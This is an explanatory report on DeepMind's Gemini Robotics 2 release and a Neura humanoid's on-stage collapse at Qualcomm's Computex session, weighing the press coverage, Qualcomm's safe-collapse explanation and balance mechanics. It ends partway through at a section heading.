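# Press Coverage of Gemini Robotics 2 and of Viral Humanoid Robot Failures

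## What Google DeepMind released in July 2026

Gemini Robotics 2 is a family of AI models for controlling robots. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released it on 30 July 2026 along with videos of a humanoid robot (one shaped like a human, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs) tidying shelves and tying a rubbish bag. That same week, a clip circulated of another maker's humanoid collapsing on stage next to a Qualcomm executive. Reporters covered both, and the footage pulls viewers toward opposite conclusions about how close anyone is to a general-purpose robot, one that can do a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. Knowing what DeepMind released, and how much of it people outside the company could try, helps in judging the coverage.

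### The three models

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), DeepMind's announcement, introduced three models. The model that moves the robot has the same name as the family, Gemini Robotics 2. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into motor commands.

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is an embodied reasoning ("ER") model. It analyzes the scene, plans the steps of a task and sends the VLA its next instruction. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's general models. It accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so another program has to carry out its instructions to move a robot.

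Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware, for places where the internet connection is slow or missing. Its selling point is that DeepMind can adapt it to a two-armed robot it has never controlled with only a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The announcement shows it running on three such platforms: Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists two known weaknesses of the model: tasks unlike those in the training data, and robots with many degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are the independent movements that a hand, arm or body can make. An elbow that only bends and straightens has one, and a full humanoid has dozens. The card also puts the risks of whole-body control outside the model's current scope, because DeepMind evaluated the model mainly on two-armed tasks with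 the robot standing in place. A news story that includes both "runs without the internet" and "controls an entire humanoid" may therefore be describing two different models.

### Following one instruction through the system

In the announcement's main example, Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, is asked to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Parada doesn't say which model did what at each moment, so readers have to infer some of the inner workings from DeepMind's general descriptions of the system.

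ER 2 receives the request. Google engineers Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers can stream video, audio or text directly into the model. A spoken sentence would therefore arrive alongside the robot's camera feed, and ER 2 has to match "watering can", "green bin" and "bottom shelf" to things in the picture.

ER 2 then produces a plan, presumably something like "go to the table, pick up the can, carry it to the shelves, put it in the green bin." For each step, it calls the VLA as a "tool", which means that it writes a request in a set format and another program executes it. Chatbots run web searches the same way. Developers decide which tools are available, and these can include a navigation system. Parada (2025) explained in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* that the previous generation's ER model sent the VLA an instruction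 in ordinary language for each step. ER 2 still outputs only text, so the hand-over probably works in much the same way.

The VLA then turns "pick up the watering can" into movement. According to the On-Device 2 card, the inputs are the instruction, camera images and numbers describing the current state of the robot's body, and the output is numbers representing actions. Picking up the watering can requires whole-body control, meaning actions that cover the legs, torso, arms and hands within a single task. Reaching down to a bottom shelf shifts the robot's weight, so a system that moves the arm without accounting for the legs risks tipping the robot over.

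A separate controller, rather than the VLA, may keep the robot upright. *CLIFT* (2026), a research paper on adapting Gemini Robotics On-Device to the Unitree G1 humanoid, describes one such arrangement. In it, the VLA outputs target angles for the arm and hand joints, plus a walking velocity and a heading. The controller, which learned by trial and error, converts these into commands for every joint and maintains balance. The VLA produces 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and computes the next stretch once the robot has finished the last.

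That is a different robot and model, and DeepMind's announcement does not settle whether Apollo 2 works the same way. But DeepMind also advises leaving balance to a low-level controller when using On-Device 2. This matters when comparing a tidy demonstration with a fall, because in a system built like the one in *CLIFT*, the software that keeps the robot upright is separate from the software that identifies the green bin, and either can fail while the other works.

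Finally, the system has to detect that the can is in the bin. ER 2 estimates progress from continuous video, so the robot can retry a failed step without restarting the whole job. Hansen and Xu report two measurements of how well ER 2 interprets video, neither of which is a success rate for the robot. When sorting video frames into five bands of progress (0–20% done, 20–40% and so on), ER 2 chose the right band 57.4% of the time. That beat earlier models and the competitors tested, and is far better than the 20% expected from guessing if the bands were equally common, but ER 2 still often misjudges how far a job has got. It did much better at finding the moment when a key event happens, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. This second skill is probably more useful for the watering can, because the robot needs to detect when the can comes to rest in the bin.

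ER 2 also works on the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. According to Hansen and Xu, this removes the awkward pauses while the robot's software catches up.

### When a person does the moving

Hansen and Xu evaluated ER 2 with a real VLA, with a simulated one, and with a person in the VLA's place, controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). Robot makers use teleoperation to collect training data, and some have used it in public demonstrations, where an audience can easily think the robot is acting on its own. Its use in Hansen and Xu's tests is reasonable because, when a competent human controls the movement, a poor result points to the planning.

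The existence of that test is not evidence that anyone was steering Apollo 2 in the July videos. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, describes robots that "autonomously solve a range of complex tasks". "Autonomously" means only that no person controls the robot's movements at the time, so a robot can tie a bag autonomously after training on many examples of that task. The company also makes a stronger claim on the page, that Gemini Robotics 2 can complete tasks it has not been trained on, which requires separate evidence.

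### The robots and their hands

DeepMind showed the VLA on more than one robot, though Apollo 2 got most of the attention. Apollo 2 used the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, to tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. It also ran with hands from another maker, Inspire, according to *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a report on the trade site humanoid.guide. The other main platform was the Franka Duo, a pair of robot arms, shown with two-fingered Robotiq grippers. Its tasks included packing objects tightly together.

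According to humanoid.guide, the same checkpoint (a saved version of the trained model) ran all three set-ups. This may be the most interesting detail in the release for general-purpose robots, and it is hard to convey in a video. Skills learned on one robot have tended not to transfer to another, because robots differ in their joints, sensors and proportions. A single model that can control a humanoid with either of two kinds of hand, and also a pair of arms with pincers, has overcome at least some of those differences.

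DeepMind reported much higher success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 with a simple gripper than on most tasks using a five-fingered hand. The gripper mostly opens and closes, while the SharpaWave hand needs 22 movements coordinated at once.

Hansen and Xu also connected ER 2 to Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. ER 2 used Spot's existing navigation and arm controls to have it fetch a snack on request. In another demonstration, DeepMind had ER 2 coordinate Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo on a shared job.

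### Who could use it

Any developer could use ER 2 through Google AI Studio and the Gemini API from the day of release. Business customers could use it in a private preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The terms forbid safety-critical uses, such as healthcare and transportation.

DeepMind offered the two VLAs, Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2, only to early-access partners, with a waitlist for everyone else. A reporter writing that week could have tried the planner but, unless they were a partner, could not have tried the model behind the walking, the crouching and the knots. The evidence for those abilities was DeepMind's own videos and figures. humanoid.guide's main caveat was that the release came with no independent test results and no count of robots in actual use.

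### What was new, and what DeepMind admitted

The biggest change from the 2025 models was that Gemini Robotics 2 could also control a humanoid's legs and make it bend. The earlier models could already run humanoids, including the earlier Apollo, but they controlled only the upper body, for tasks at a table. Table work is much more forgiving because everything is within reach and the robot doesn't have to keep its balance while walking. Using its legs and bending let the robot reach floors and low shelves, but also made it possible for it to fall over.

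Much of the rest had precedents. Gemini Robotics 1.5 had already paired a planner with a VLA in September 2025. It had also shown some transfer between bodies. DeepMind reported then that tasks trained only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, also worked on Apollo and on Franka arms. The access terms were similar too, with the planner open to developers and the VLA reserved for selected partners. The first On-Device model, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in June 2025, also went to trusted testers. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) had introduced ER 2's direct predecessor only a few months earlier, on 14 April. ER 2 added closer tracking of progress on video, coordination of several robots, and more reliable handling of jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. DeepMind also published a new safety benchmark for the planner.

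DeepMind is fairly frank in the announcement about what the robots still do badly. Parada concedes that they "have more to advance in movement speed", and that the team is still working on precision and speed to reach human-level dexterity. humanoid.guide also quotes DeepMind's view that work with multi-fingered hands "remains challenging". Few people would want to pay for a robot that takes many times as long as a person to clear a shelf, though it can still be a research success.

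They seem slightly at odds with the announcement's largest claim, that Gemini Robotics 2 marks "an important milestone" toward solving artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the physical world, which would let a robot do anything a human can do. DeepMind had used the same words about Gemini Robotics 1.5 ten months earlier. Neither announcement gives a test for reaching AGI or a measure of how far away it is. The phrase is best read as a statement of DeepMind's goal. The change from upper-body to whole-body control is a better guide to what it had achieved by July.

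### Timeline

- **Early June 2026.** A 4NE-1 humanoid from Neura Robotics, running on Qualcomm hardware, collapses during a Qualcomm presentation at Computex, a technology trade show in Taipei. The exact day is uncertain. NVIDIA's schedule puts a Computex robotics forum on 2 June, and Arabian Reseller's *Industry Leaders Highlight Explosive Robotics Growth at COMPUTEX 2026* (2026) places both Qualcomm and a walking humanoid at that forum, which makes 2 June plausible.
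- **25 July.** The clip is already viral, according to RT en Español's *Fracaso épico* (2026), from a Russian state outlet. TechSpot (2026) also remarks on the gap between the event and the video's appearance online.
- **28 July.** Qualcomm's explanation, that a safety system folded the robot up, is in circulation by now. It appears in Life.ru's *Робот Qualcomm «умер» прямо во время презентации на Computex 2026* (2026).
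- **30 July.** Google DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2, ER 2 and On-Device 2.
- **31 July.** A full statement from Qualcomm, describing a designed "safe-collapse" sequence, appears in an update to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote* (2026).
- **10 November.** DeepMind publishes Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable VLA according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The model in the July videos is no longer the company's best.

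## The humanoid that collapsed during Qualcomm's Computex presentation

The robot in the clip carried a computer onto a stage and fell over while standing beside the person presenting it. Qualcomm, the American chip company that designed the computer, described the fall as a safety system working properly, while most reporters described it as a crash. Qualcomm's version is more plausible than the jokes suggest, but its claim that the robot went down onto its knees, the detail viewers can most easily check, is a poor match for what reporters saw.

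### What happened on stage

Tom's Hardware gave the fullest account. The robot shuffled onstage carrying a Dragonwing IQ10 Robotics Reference Design on a glass tray. This is a ready-made robot computer that Qualcomm wants other companies to build into their machines. The presenter picked up the computer and showed it to the audience, who applauded. The robot turned to face the crowd, and he continued his talk.

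Seconds later the robot collapsed, suddenly and loudly, and the presenter spun out of the way. It lay bent over backwards for about a second, then briefly raised one hand. Stagehands in black covered it with purple cloth, and three of them carried it out through the side doors while the presenter finished his script. The tray was undamaged. The stagehands dropped the robot on the way out, according to TechSpot and John's *This video of an AI robot collapsing mid-presentation gets funnier every time*, published by the design site Creative Bloq.

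Deccan Chronicle's *Humanoid Robot Powered by Qualcomm Collapses on Stage at Computex 2026* describes the cloth as black, a minor difference from other accounts. Reports also disagree about the direction of the fall, which matters more because Qualcomm's explanation depends on it. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware say the robot folded backwards, but a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Фіаско у прямому ефірі* (2026), and a Serbian one, *Qualcomm humanoidni robot se srušio tokom demonstracije uživo* (2026), say it landed on its face.

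These two reports are probably not independent. Both describe the robot walking carefully beside the presenter, falling with a loud thud, raising a fist and failing to get up, in the same order and nearly the same words. One may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third. InternetUA also reports that the fall interrupted the presentation, whereas Tom's Hardware reports that the presenter finished and the audience clapped. The evidence better supports the version in which the robot fell backward.

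### Whose robot it was

The German company Neura Robotics built the robot, and Qualcomm supplied the computing. Tom's Hardware calls it the 4NE-1, and TechSpot identifies it as the 4NE1 Gen 3.5, which is 5 feet 9 inches tall (about 175 cm) and runs for six to eight hours on swappable batteries. The companies had announced their collaboration in March, when Qualcomm (2026) presented it as a way to bring humanoids to market faster, with Qualcomm processors in Neura's robots.

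Many viewers would not have learned this from the coverage. John calls the humanoid "the company's robot", meaning Qualcomm's, and RT en Español and Life.ru also attribute it to Qualcomm. The Deccan Chronicle says only that Qualcomm "powered" it. TechRadar's *This hilarious robot collapse reminds me that robot development is nowhere near*, which also set the clip beside DeepMind's video, describes a robot running on a Qualcomm chip. Both descriptions are accurate but leave out the manufacturer.

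Qualcomm also invested in Neura. GTAI's *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026), from Germany's trade and investment agency, lists Qualcomm among the twelve main investors in a Neura funding round that could reach $1.4 billion. GTAI published this on 11 June, probably little more than a week after the fall. So the only company to explain the fall publicly had supplied the robot's computer, hosted the presentation and invested in the manufacturer.

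### Who was presenting, and when

Tom's Hardware, TechSpot and John do not name the presenter. The most likely candidate is Nakul Duggal, who runs Qualcomm's robotics business. Arabian Reseller reported that Duggal demonstrated a full-sized humanoid live and introduced the IQ10 design at the Computex robotics forum on 2 June. NVIDIA's schedule lists the opening talk as ending at 9:55, and Duggal spoke next. If the clip shows this session, the robot fell at around 10 a.m. Taipei time.

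Some sources suggest instead that the presenter was Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive. The Tom's Hardware headline places the fall in the company's "keynote", and Qualcomm's *Computex 2026 Press Kit* (2026) lists Amon's keynote separately from Duggal's forum session. According to HotHardware, Amon showed the IQ10 design in a keynote. *Physical AI and Robotics Take Center Stage at Computex Taipei 2026* (2026), a review of the show by the market research firm IDC, says Amon brought a full-sized humanoid on stage.

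There may have been two robots. AllMind's *Tether Backs German Robotics Startup Neura in $1.4 Billion Round* places a smaller Neura humanoid, the 4NE1 Mini, in Amon's keynote, though it is a news aggregator's summary and not a strong source. If that's right, IDC probably merged the two appearances, and the full-sized robot that fell was with Duggal. This explanation fits the evidence best, but no outlet has confirmed it.

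### Why the story broke in late July

Arabian Reseller and IDC both wrote about a full-sized humanoid on Qualcomm's stage, but neither mentioned a fall, though IDC was writing as late as 29 June. Perhaps their writers missed it, were describing a different session, or thought it too minor for an article about the robotics market. A reader following the show in June would have learned only that Qualcomm had demonstrated a humanoid live.

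A forum session is also easy to overlook. Qualcomm's press kit has eight photographs of Amon's keynote and two of Duggal's session, and the only video it lists is a promotional film about the IQ10. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both embedded the same Reddit post of the clip, titled "Robot powered by Qualcomm's new AI chip dies mid-presentation". Tom's Hardware calls the clip "late-emerging", but neither outlet explains the delay. The fall was about eight weeks old by the last week of July, but a viewer who came across the clip then could easily have mistaken it for that week's news, and therefore for a response of sorts to DeepMind's release.

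The Reddit title focused on Qualcomm and its AI chip, and most of the coverage did the same. Tom's Hardware treated the fall mainly as a failed demonstration and compared it to the crash of Windows 98 during a Bill Gates presentation. TechSpot opened by calling the fall further evidence that nobody needs to fear a robot takeover, though it added that other robots, such as the Russian AIdol, had also fallen in public. John enjoyed the fall as slapstick and ended by promising to picture this robot whenever anybody talks about how powerful AI is becoming.

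The Deccan Chronicle's brisker account took Qualcomm's explanation from "a news report" and mainly added that Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing its own humanoid, had replied with a laughing emoji. In the Israeli business daily Globes, *פחד קהל?* ("Stage fright?") (ריזמן, 2026) drew a milder lesson, that the technology has advanced but still has faults.

The clip supports little more than that milder lesson. TechSpot makes fun of the contrast between the collapse and the computer's 700 TOPS (700 trillion operations per second), but a robot uses that kind of processing power mostly to interpret camera images and instructions. Staying upright takes far less computation and depends on the right commands reaching the motors on time, which a loose cable can prevent even in a robot with a very capable AI model.

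Reporters who saw the same footage also had opposite impressions of the people in it. John saw "frantic" attempts to cover the robot with a sheet that was too small. Tom's Hardware, like many people on social media, thought the stagehands were strikingly calm and well prepared. If they did have a cloth ready, somebody had thought a fall was possible, but that would be ordinary caution with a prototype and tells us little about whether the fall was planned.

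### Qualcomm's explanation

Qualcomm said that a "brief communication glitch" triggered a fault in the prototype, which started a controlled shutdown. As part of the shutdown, the company said, the robot went through a planned "safe-collapse", "lowering itself to its knees" so as not to harm anyone or anything nearby. Qualcomm concluded that the safety systems had "worked as intended" and said the incident had produced useful data for making robots more reliable.

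TechSpot dismissed this as corporate spin and joked that Qualcomm would have praised a self-destruct mechanism if the robot had exploded. Other outlets mostly repeated the account, but some omitted its most testable part, the detail about the knees. The Deccan Chronicle reports a safe collapse without mentioning the knees. 凤凰网's *高通回应“NEURA 4NE-1人形机器人倒地* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the Tom's Hardware story, also omits them from its translation of the statement. The same article says a few lines earlier that the robot fell backwards, and without the knees the two descriptions no longer appear to conflict.

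Qualcomm's statement and the Tom's Hardware report conflict, at least in part. "Lowering itself" suggests a controlled descent that ends in a kneel, while Tom's Hardware describes a very sudden and noisy collapse that ended in a backbend. Both accounts could be partly right if the robot began to kneel and failed to finish. When a robot's legs give way while its feet stay planted, its knees can travel forward and down to the floor. If nothing then holds the hips, the torso continues backwards over the heels. In that case, Qualcomm's statement would describe the design accurately but make the result sound better than it was.

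Other details help Qualcomm's case. According to Tom's Hardware, the robot had finished walking and was standing when it fell, so a trip or a misplaced foot is unlikely. A fault that interrupted its control fits better. The raised hand suggests that the robot probably still had some power about a second after it fell, since lifting an arm off the floor normally takes a powered motor. That would be odd if a simple power cut had caused the collapse. It fits a staged shutdown, but it would also fit a failure in one system that left the arm working.

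No outlet reported an injury, but the presenter was close enough to jump aside, and TechRadar wrote that the robot landed at his feet. One fall with no reported injuries is weak evidence that the sequence protects people and objects nearby.

The most important question is whether the robot's software commanded the descent, which no camera could record. The robot's logs could show this if they recorded the force and position of each joint. The motors would have resisted the fall in a planned kneel and gone slack in a plain failure. These logs may well be among the "valuable real-world data" that Qualcomm mentioned, but the company published none of that data with its statement. Neura's engineers presumably know the answer, but the reports quote only Qualcomm.

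Qualcomm also didn't say what had stopped communicating with what. The possibilities have very different implications:

- The link between the robot's main computer and its joints may have dropped out. This would be the most embarrassing for Qualcomm. In a blog post introducing the IQ10 design shortly before the show, Qualcomm (2026) promoted its connections for "precise motion control and consistent timing".
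- A sensor may have stopped reporting. The same post advertises built-in sensor connections that keep data streams aligned and reduce delays.
- A wireless link to a person backstage may have failed. Some robots stop automatically when they lose the signal from an operator's emergency-stop button. A trade show full of phones and Wi-Fi would be a hard place to keep such a signal, and the fault would then say little about the robot's computer or its balance.

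In March, Duggal had said that robots' decisions "must happen instantly, reliably, and locally", without depending only on the cloud for safety. Whichever link failed at Computex, the robot could not stay standing without it.

### Why a stopped robot falls

A factory robot arm stays in place when it stops because it is bolted to the floor and brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stand still. Sensors measure how far the body is tilting, how fast the tilt is changing and where each joint is. A controller uses these readings to estimate whether the robot's weight is still over its feet, then calculates how hard each motor should push to correct any drift. This cycle typically repeats hundreds of times a second. As in the system for the Unitree G1 described earlier, this controller can be separate from the AI that recognises objects and follows instructions.

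The cycle has to be fast because a lean feeds itself. The further the body tips, the more strongly gravity pulls it over. For a small lean, with ankles that have stopped pushing back, the angle grows roughly in proportion to

e^(t√(g/h))

where t is time, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the robot's centre of mass. Suppose that height is 0.9 metres, a reasonable guess for a robot this tall. The lean then doubles about every fifth of a second, and one degree becomes sixteen in about a second. Correcting one degree takes a small push at the ankle. By sixteen, the robot needs to take a step, and a robot that has shut down can't.

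Buckling is even faster. Humanoids often stand with their knees slightly bent, so the knee motors constantly carry part of the body's weight. If those motors go slack, the hips drop. A free fall of half a metre takes about a third of a second, and friction in the gears adds a little time. To an audience, this would look much like what Tom's Hardware described.

### Freezing, kneeling or cutting power

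A designer who expects faults has to choose what the robot does when one occurs, and each choice can go wrong. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three basic options. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power. A category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Freezing resembles category 2. The motors, or brakes if the robot has them, lock every joint in position. This can work when both feet are flat on the ground and the weight is between them, which may have been roughly the Computex robot's position. A robot that freezes mid-step topples over with its joints locked. If it is 175 cm tall, it can hit someone standing well over a metre away, whereas one that folds up lands closer to its own feet. A deliberate collapse therefore isn't an absurd idea.

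Kneeling is closer to category 1. The robot uses its last second or so of control to lower its weight before switching off. This is the safest of the three options for the robot and anyone nearby, but it needs working motors, and usually working sensors and communications, just when something has failed. If the main computer can no longer reach the joints, it can't direct a kneel, so each joint needs its own fallback, such as using its motor as a brake to let the leg sink slowly. The noise at Computex suggests that the braking was weak, late or absent.

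Cutting power is the simplest way to stop a robot and the least prone to electrical mistakes. It is also the right choice if the robot is crushing somebody's hand. But a two-legged robot will nearly always fall when its power is cut.

Rafael Sotomayor, chief executive of the rival chip company NXP, made a related argument in a keynote at the same show. According to IDC, he argued that a robot's intelligence should be spread through its body so that no single failure can stop the whole machine. Sotomayor was selling chips for that purpose, but the reasoning holds for balance, because a leg that can brake its own fall doesn't need to wait for instructions.

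ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was written largely for fixed arms, which can usually be stopped safely by removing power. A separate standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, was being drafted in 2025. Such projects can take three years, so it is probably still unfinished in late 2026. Until it is published, buyers have no common standard for checking how a humanoid falls. Qualcomm called its robot's fall a "safe-collapse", but the public has only the company's word for that.

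## TechRadar's comparison of the two videos

Most reporters treated the robot's fall at Computex as a joke at Qualcomm's expense. Lance Ulanoff, TechRadar's editor at large, compared the clip with DeepMind's video of Apollo 2 to make a case about humanoid robots in general. His judgement about home robots is sensible, but his guess about the fall is probably wrong.

### The argument

Ulanoff rates "humanoid accomplishment" on the Cantril Scale, a survey measure in which people rate their lives on an imaginary ladder, from the worst possible life at the bottom to the best possible life at the top. He puts the robot that collapsed on the bottom step and Apollo 2 on the top.

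He sees real progress and credits it to foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many jobs) and to training robots in simulation at scale. But he thinks most humanoids are still more like the robot on the floor, so he is tired of companies that promise robots in the home "this year, let alone within the next five years", and evidently believes neither deadline.

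He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody designed homes, offices and streets to help robots avoid mistakes. People cope by constantly learning and adapting, and he thinks DeepMind is pursuing the same ability. He sees "wholly centralized, whole-body control" as new, and contrasts it with robots in which separate sensors govern movement and touch while a person steers or pre-programs the main motions. He adds that Tesla, Figure and "Neo" (a robot made by 1X) might develop faster if they adopted something like it.

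The article is more coherent than its headline, which says a "huge breakthrough" could "change all that". Ulanoff describes Gemini Robotics 2 as still in the research phase. One can consistently think that DeepMind has made a large advance and that hardly anyone will own a robot housekeeper by 2031.

Apollo 2's place at the top of the ladder is harder to defend. According to humanoid.guide, it tied the rubbish bag in 44% of attempts. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* calls the demonstrations a real step forward but describes the robots as slow and the field as far from ready for the home. Apollo 2 is nowhere near the top if that means the best a humanoid could possibly do. Its video is easily the better of the two, but a ladder that ranks only two videos doesn't measure much.

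### How alike the two videos are

| | Computex clip | DeepMind video |
|---|---|---|
| Live or recorded | Live, in front of an audience | Recorded, then published by DeepMind |
| Chance to repeat a take | None | Yes, before publication |
| Robot and maker | 4NE-1, Neura Robotics | Apollo 2, Apptronik |
| What the named company supplied | Qualcomm: the robot's computer | DeepMind: the AI models that plan tasks and choose movements |
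| Task | Carry a computer on stage, then stand beside the presenter | Walk, reach and bend to tidy shelves; tie a rubbish bag |
| Known cause of failure | A "communication glitch", according to Qualcomm | None; the robot completes its tasks |

Ulanoff sorts humanoids into a "Qualcomm-chip-powered" camp and an "Apollo and DeepMind camp", but the two camps could overlap. Qualcomm supplied a computer and DeepMind supplied software, so a robot could in principle run a DeepMind model on Qualcomm hardware and belong to both.

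The chance to repeat a take matters a great deal at these success rates. Suppose a robot ties a bag in 44% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the last. Then the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.56⁵ ≈ 0.94

A film crew with an afternoon to spare will almost certainly get its shot, while a presenter who tries the same thing once on stage will more likely than not end up with an untied bag. None of this shows that DeepMind needed more than one take. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* (2026), Google describes the footage as "real-time", which should rule out speeding it up but doesn't indicate how many takes were filmed.

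Selection also affected the Computex clip, which people shared because the robot fell. Few would have shared a clip of a humanoid standing beside a man in a suit. Since DeepMind published successes and Reddit users spread a failure, the robots would seem far apart in ability even if they were equally good.

As Ulanoff acknowledges, the robot that fell had already done its job by delivering the computer. Falling while standing still, which looks easy, is embarrassing, but it is almost no evidence of whether the 4NE-1 could have put a watering can in a bin. DeepMind's video also doesn't show how Apollo 2 would behave after a fault like the one Qualcomm described.

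### Would DeepMind's system have kept the robot upright?

After describing the fall and the robot's slow entrance, Ulanoff suspects that the robot would have "done better" with DeepMind's new system. His comparison is hypothetical, because the robot fell before DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, and DeepMind demonstrated the model on other robots. In the fairest version of the hypothetical, the robot would have the same Neura body, motors and wiring, but DeepMind's models would choose its movements.

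If Qualcomm is right about the cause, the suspicion is wrong in most versions of what happened. A VLA produces movement commands, which have to reach the motors. If the link to the joints drops out, even excellent commands are lost. If a balance sensor stops sending data, the controller that keeps the robot upright loses that information, whichever model is choosing the next task.

DeepMind's guidance also separates choosing movements from staying upright. In *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, the announcement of the first Gemini Robotics, Parada (2025) listed keeping a mobile robot stable among the "classic safety measures" of robotics and described connecting DeepMind's planner to low-level controllers specific to each robot body. Google DeepMind (2026) gives similar advice in the model card for On-Device 2, and adds that developers should build safety mechanisms for their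 hardware. A designed collapse is one such mechanism, so Neura, or whoever wrote the 4NE-1's shutdown sequence, would still have had to write one if the robot had used DeepMind's model, and the robot might well have gone down the same way.

So "wholly centralized" is misleading if it suggests that one model does everything. *CLIFT* shows why engineers might not want that, since its VLA issues commands for 1.6 seconds of movement at a time. If nothing else corrected the balance of a robot as tall as the 4NE-1, a lean of a tenth of a degree would grow to roughly 20 degrees before the next commands. Apollo 2 may well update its movements more often, but some part of the system has to react much faster than that.

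DeepMind advertises that its robots can correct themselves when a step fails, but the planner that Hansen and Xu describe relies on video to spot failed steps. A motor that has stopped receiving commands is a different sort of failure, and the robot may already have fallen by the time its cameras show the problem.

Ulanoff didn't have Qualcomm's explanation when he wrote the sentence, so his own guesses are also worth considering. One was a flat battery. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) gives the robot six to eight hours of running time, so a flat battery would mean somebody had forgotten to charge it or swap the pack. No AI model can make a robot stand without power. A planner with access to the battery reading could perhaps have kept the robot off the stage, but a few lines of ordinary code could have done the same.

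His other guess was an "onboard error", and he could be right about that. If the software choosing the robot's movements made a bad choice, better software might have avoided it. But the robot was standing still, so the software had very little to choose.

DeepMind's system might have helped the presenter more than the robot. Parada reports that the planner can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and The Next Web adds that it resumes only once the space is clear. With a cautious setting, the robot might have stopped well short of the presenter, leaving him to fetch the computer himself, and he would have been further away when it fell. But "safe stop" doesn't specify what a two-legged robot should do with its body once it stops, a question the Computex robot's designers also faced.

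Ulanoff may have meant that DeepMind's models would have "done better" at the whole performance, since he also disliked the robot's walk, which reminded him of a 1960s idea of the future. That reading is more generous, but Parada admits that DeepMind's robots need to move faster, so the models might not have made the robot walk briskly either.

An engineer could settle the question by running one 4NE-1 with its existing software and then with Gemini Robotics 2, interrupting the same connection at the same moment dozens of times, and counting the falls. Since November, the obvious model to test has been Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada presents as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. Neither Tom's Hardware nor TechSpot reports what software was controlling the 4NE-1's movements in June or whether a person was operating it, so the coverage doesn't establish even the starting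 point for such a test.

### Are most humanoids disappointing?

Ulanoff's broader claim, that most humanoids are closer to the fallen robot than to Apollo 2, could be right even if he is wrong about the cause of the fall. His evidence for it is that he has covered robotics for a quarter of a century and has "watched the trajectory".

Technology reporters mostly see robots when a company chooses to show them, on a prepared stage or in a finished video. If the machines still disappoint a reporter who has watched them at their best for 25 years, their ordinary performance is probably worse. His experience is especially useful for judging promises, because he has had time to see which ones came true. Tesla, for instance, missed Elon Musk's target of 1,000 robots in its factories by the end of 2025, as Engadget points out.

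It is weaker evidence about what humanoids can do now. Most of those 25 years came before anyone used models like Gemini to control robots, and Ulanoff describes the recent leaps as "almost daily", so experience from the slower years can mislead. He also doesn't define his camps. A robot could belong in the lower one because it topples over, moves too slowly to be useful, or needs a person at the controls, and different companies would do badly on each.

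"The majority of humanoid robots" is also ambiguous, since it could mean most designs or most machines in existence. If one or two manufacturers build most of the machines, a single good design could make most robots decent even if most designs were hopeless.

To support the claim, an independent tester would need to draw a random sample from a list of current humanoids and give each robot the same set of chores in rooms it had not seen. The tester would publish every attempt and record completed tasks, falls, time taken and each time a person stepped in. A sample of 30 designs could be enough. If half of all designs were good enough, there would be only about a 5% chance that 20 or more of the 30 would fail, so a result like that would be fair evidence for Ulanoff's "majority". Records from paying customers, such as hours worked between breakdowns, would be better still, because customers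 can't select only the best attempts.

The same test could show where Apollo 2 belongs in Ulanoff's ranking. humanoid.guide asks whether the robot's whole-body control will hold up outside curated demonstrations and at speeds useful for real work. Until someone tests this, the top of the ranking is based on a company's video and figures, and the bottom on one failure in Taipei.

### The update of 31 July

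TechRadar added an update at 5:20 p.m. Eastern time on 31 July, after Qualcomm contacted the site to say that the robot was not a Qualcomm humanoid, although it ran on the company's "SoC" (system on a chip, a single chip that combines a computer's main parts). The update also reproduced Qualcomm's account of a communication glitch and a designed "safe-collapse".

The current text of Ulanoff's article describes the robot as powered by a Qualcomm chip. Unless TechRadar also changed that wording without mentioning it, the update's first point clears up a possible misreading rather than an error in the article. That was reasonable, but while the update says that Qualcomm didn't make the robot, neither it nor the article names Neura as the maker.

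The second point fits poorly with earlier text that TechRadar left unchanged. Ulanoff still writes there that the cause isn't clear and wonders whether somebody forgot to charge the battery. His suspicion about DeepMind also remains, with no comment on whether a communication fault affects it. Readers who stop before the last two paragraphs will be left with the battery theory.

Life.ru had already reported a version of this explanation three days earlier, and Tom's Hardware had added the full statement almost six hours before TechRadar did. Still, "not clear" was a better description than it might seem, because Ulanoff's description of a robot that "collapsed lifelessly" fits poorly with Qualcomm's account. He could have questioned the statement on that basis, but the update prints it without comment.

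### What Ulanoff wrote in March 2025

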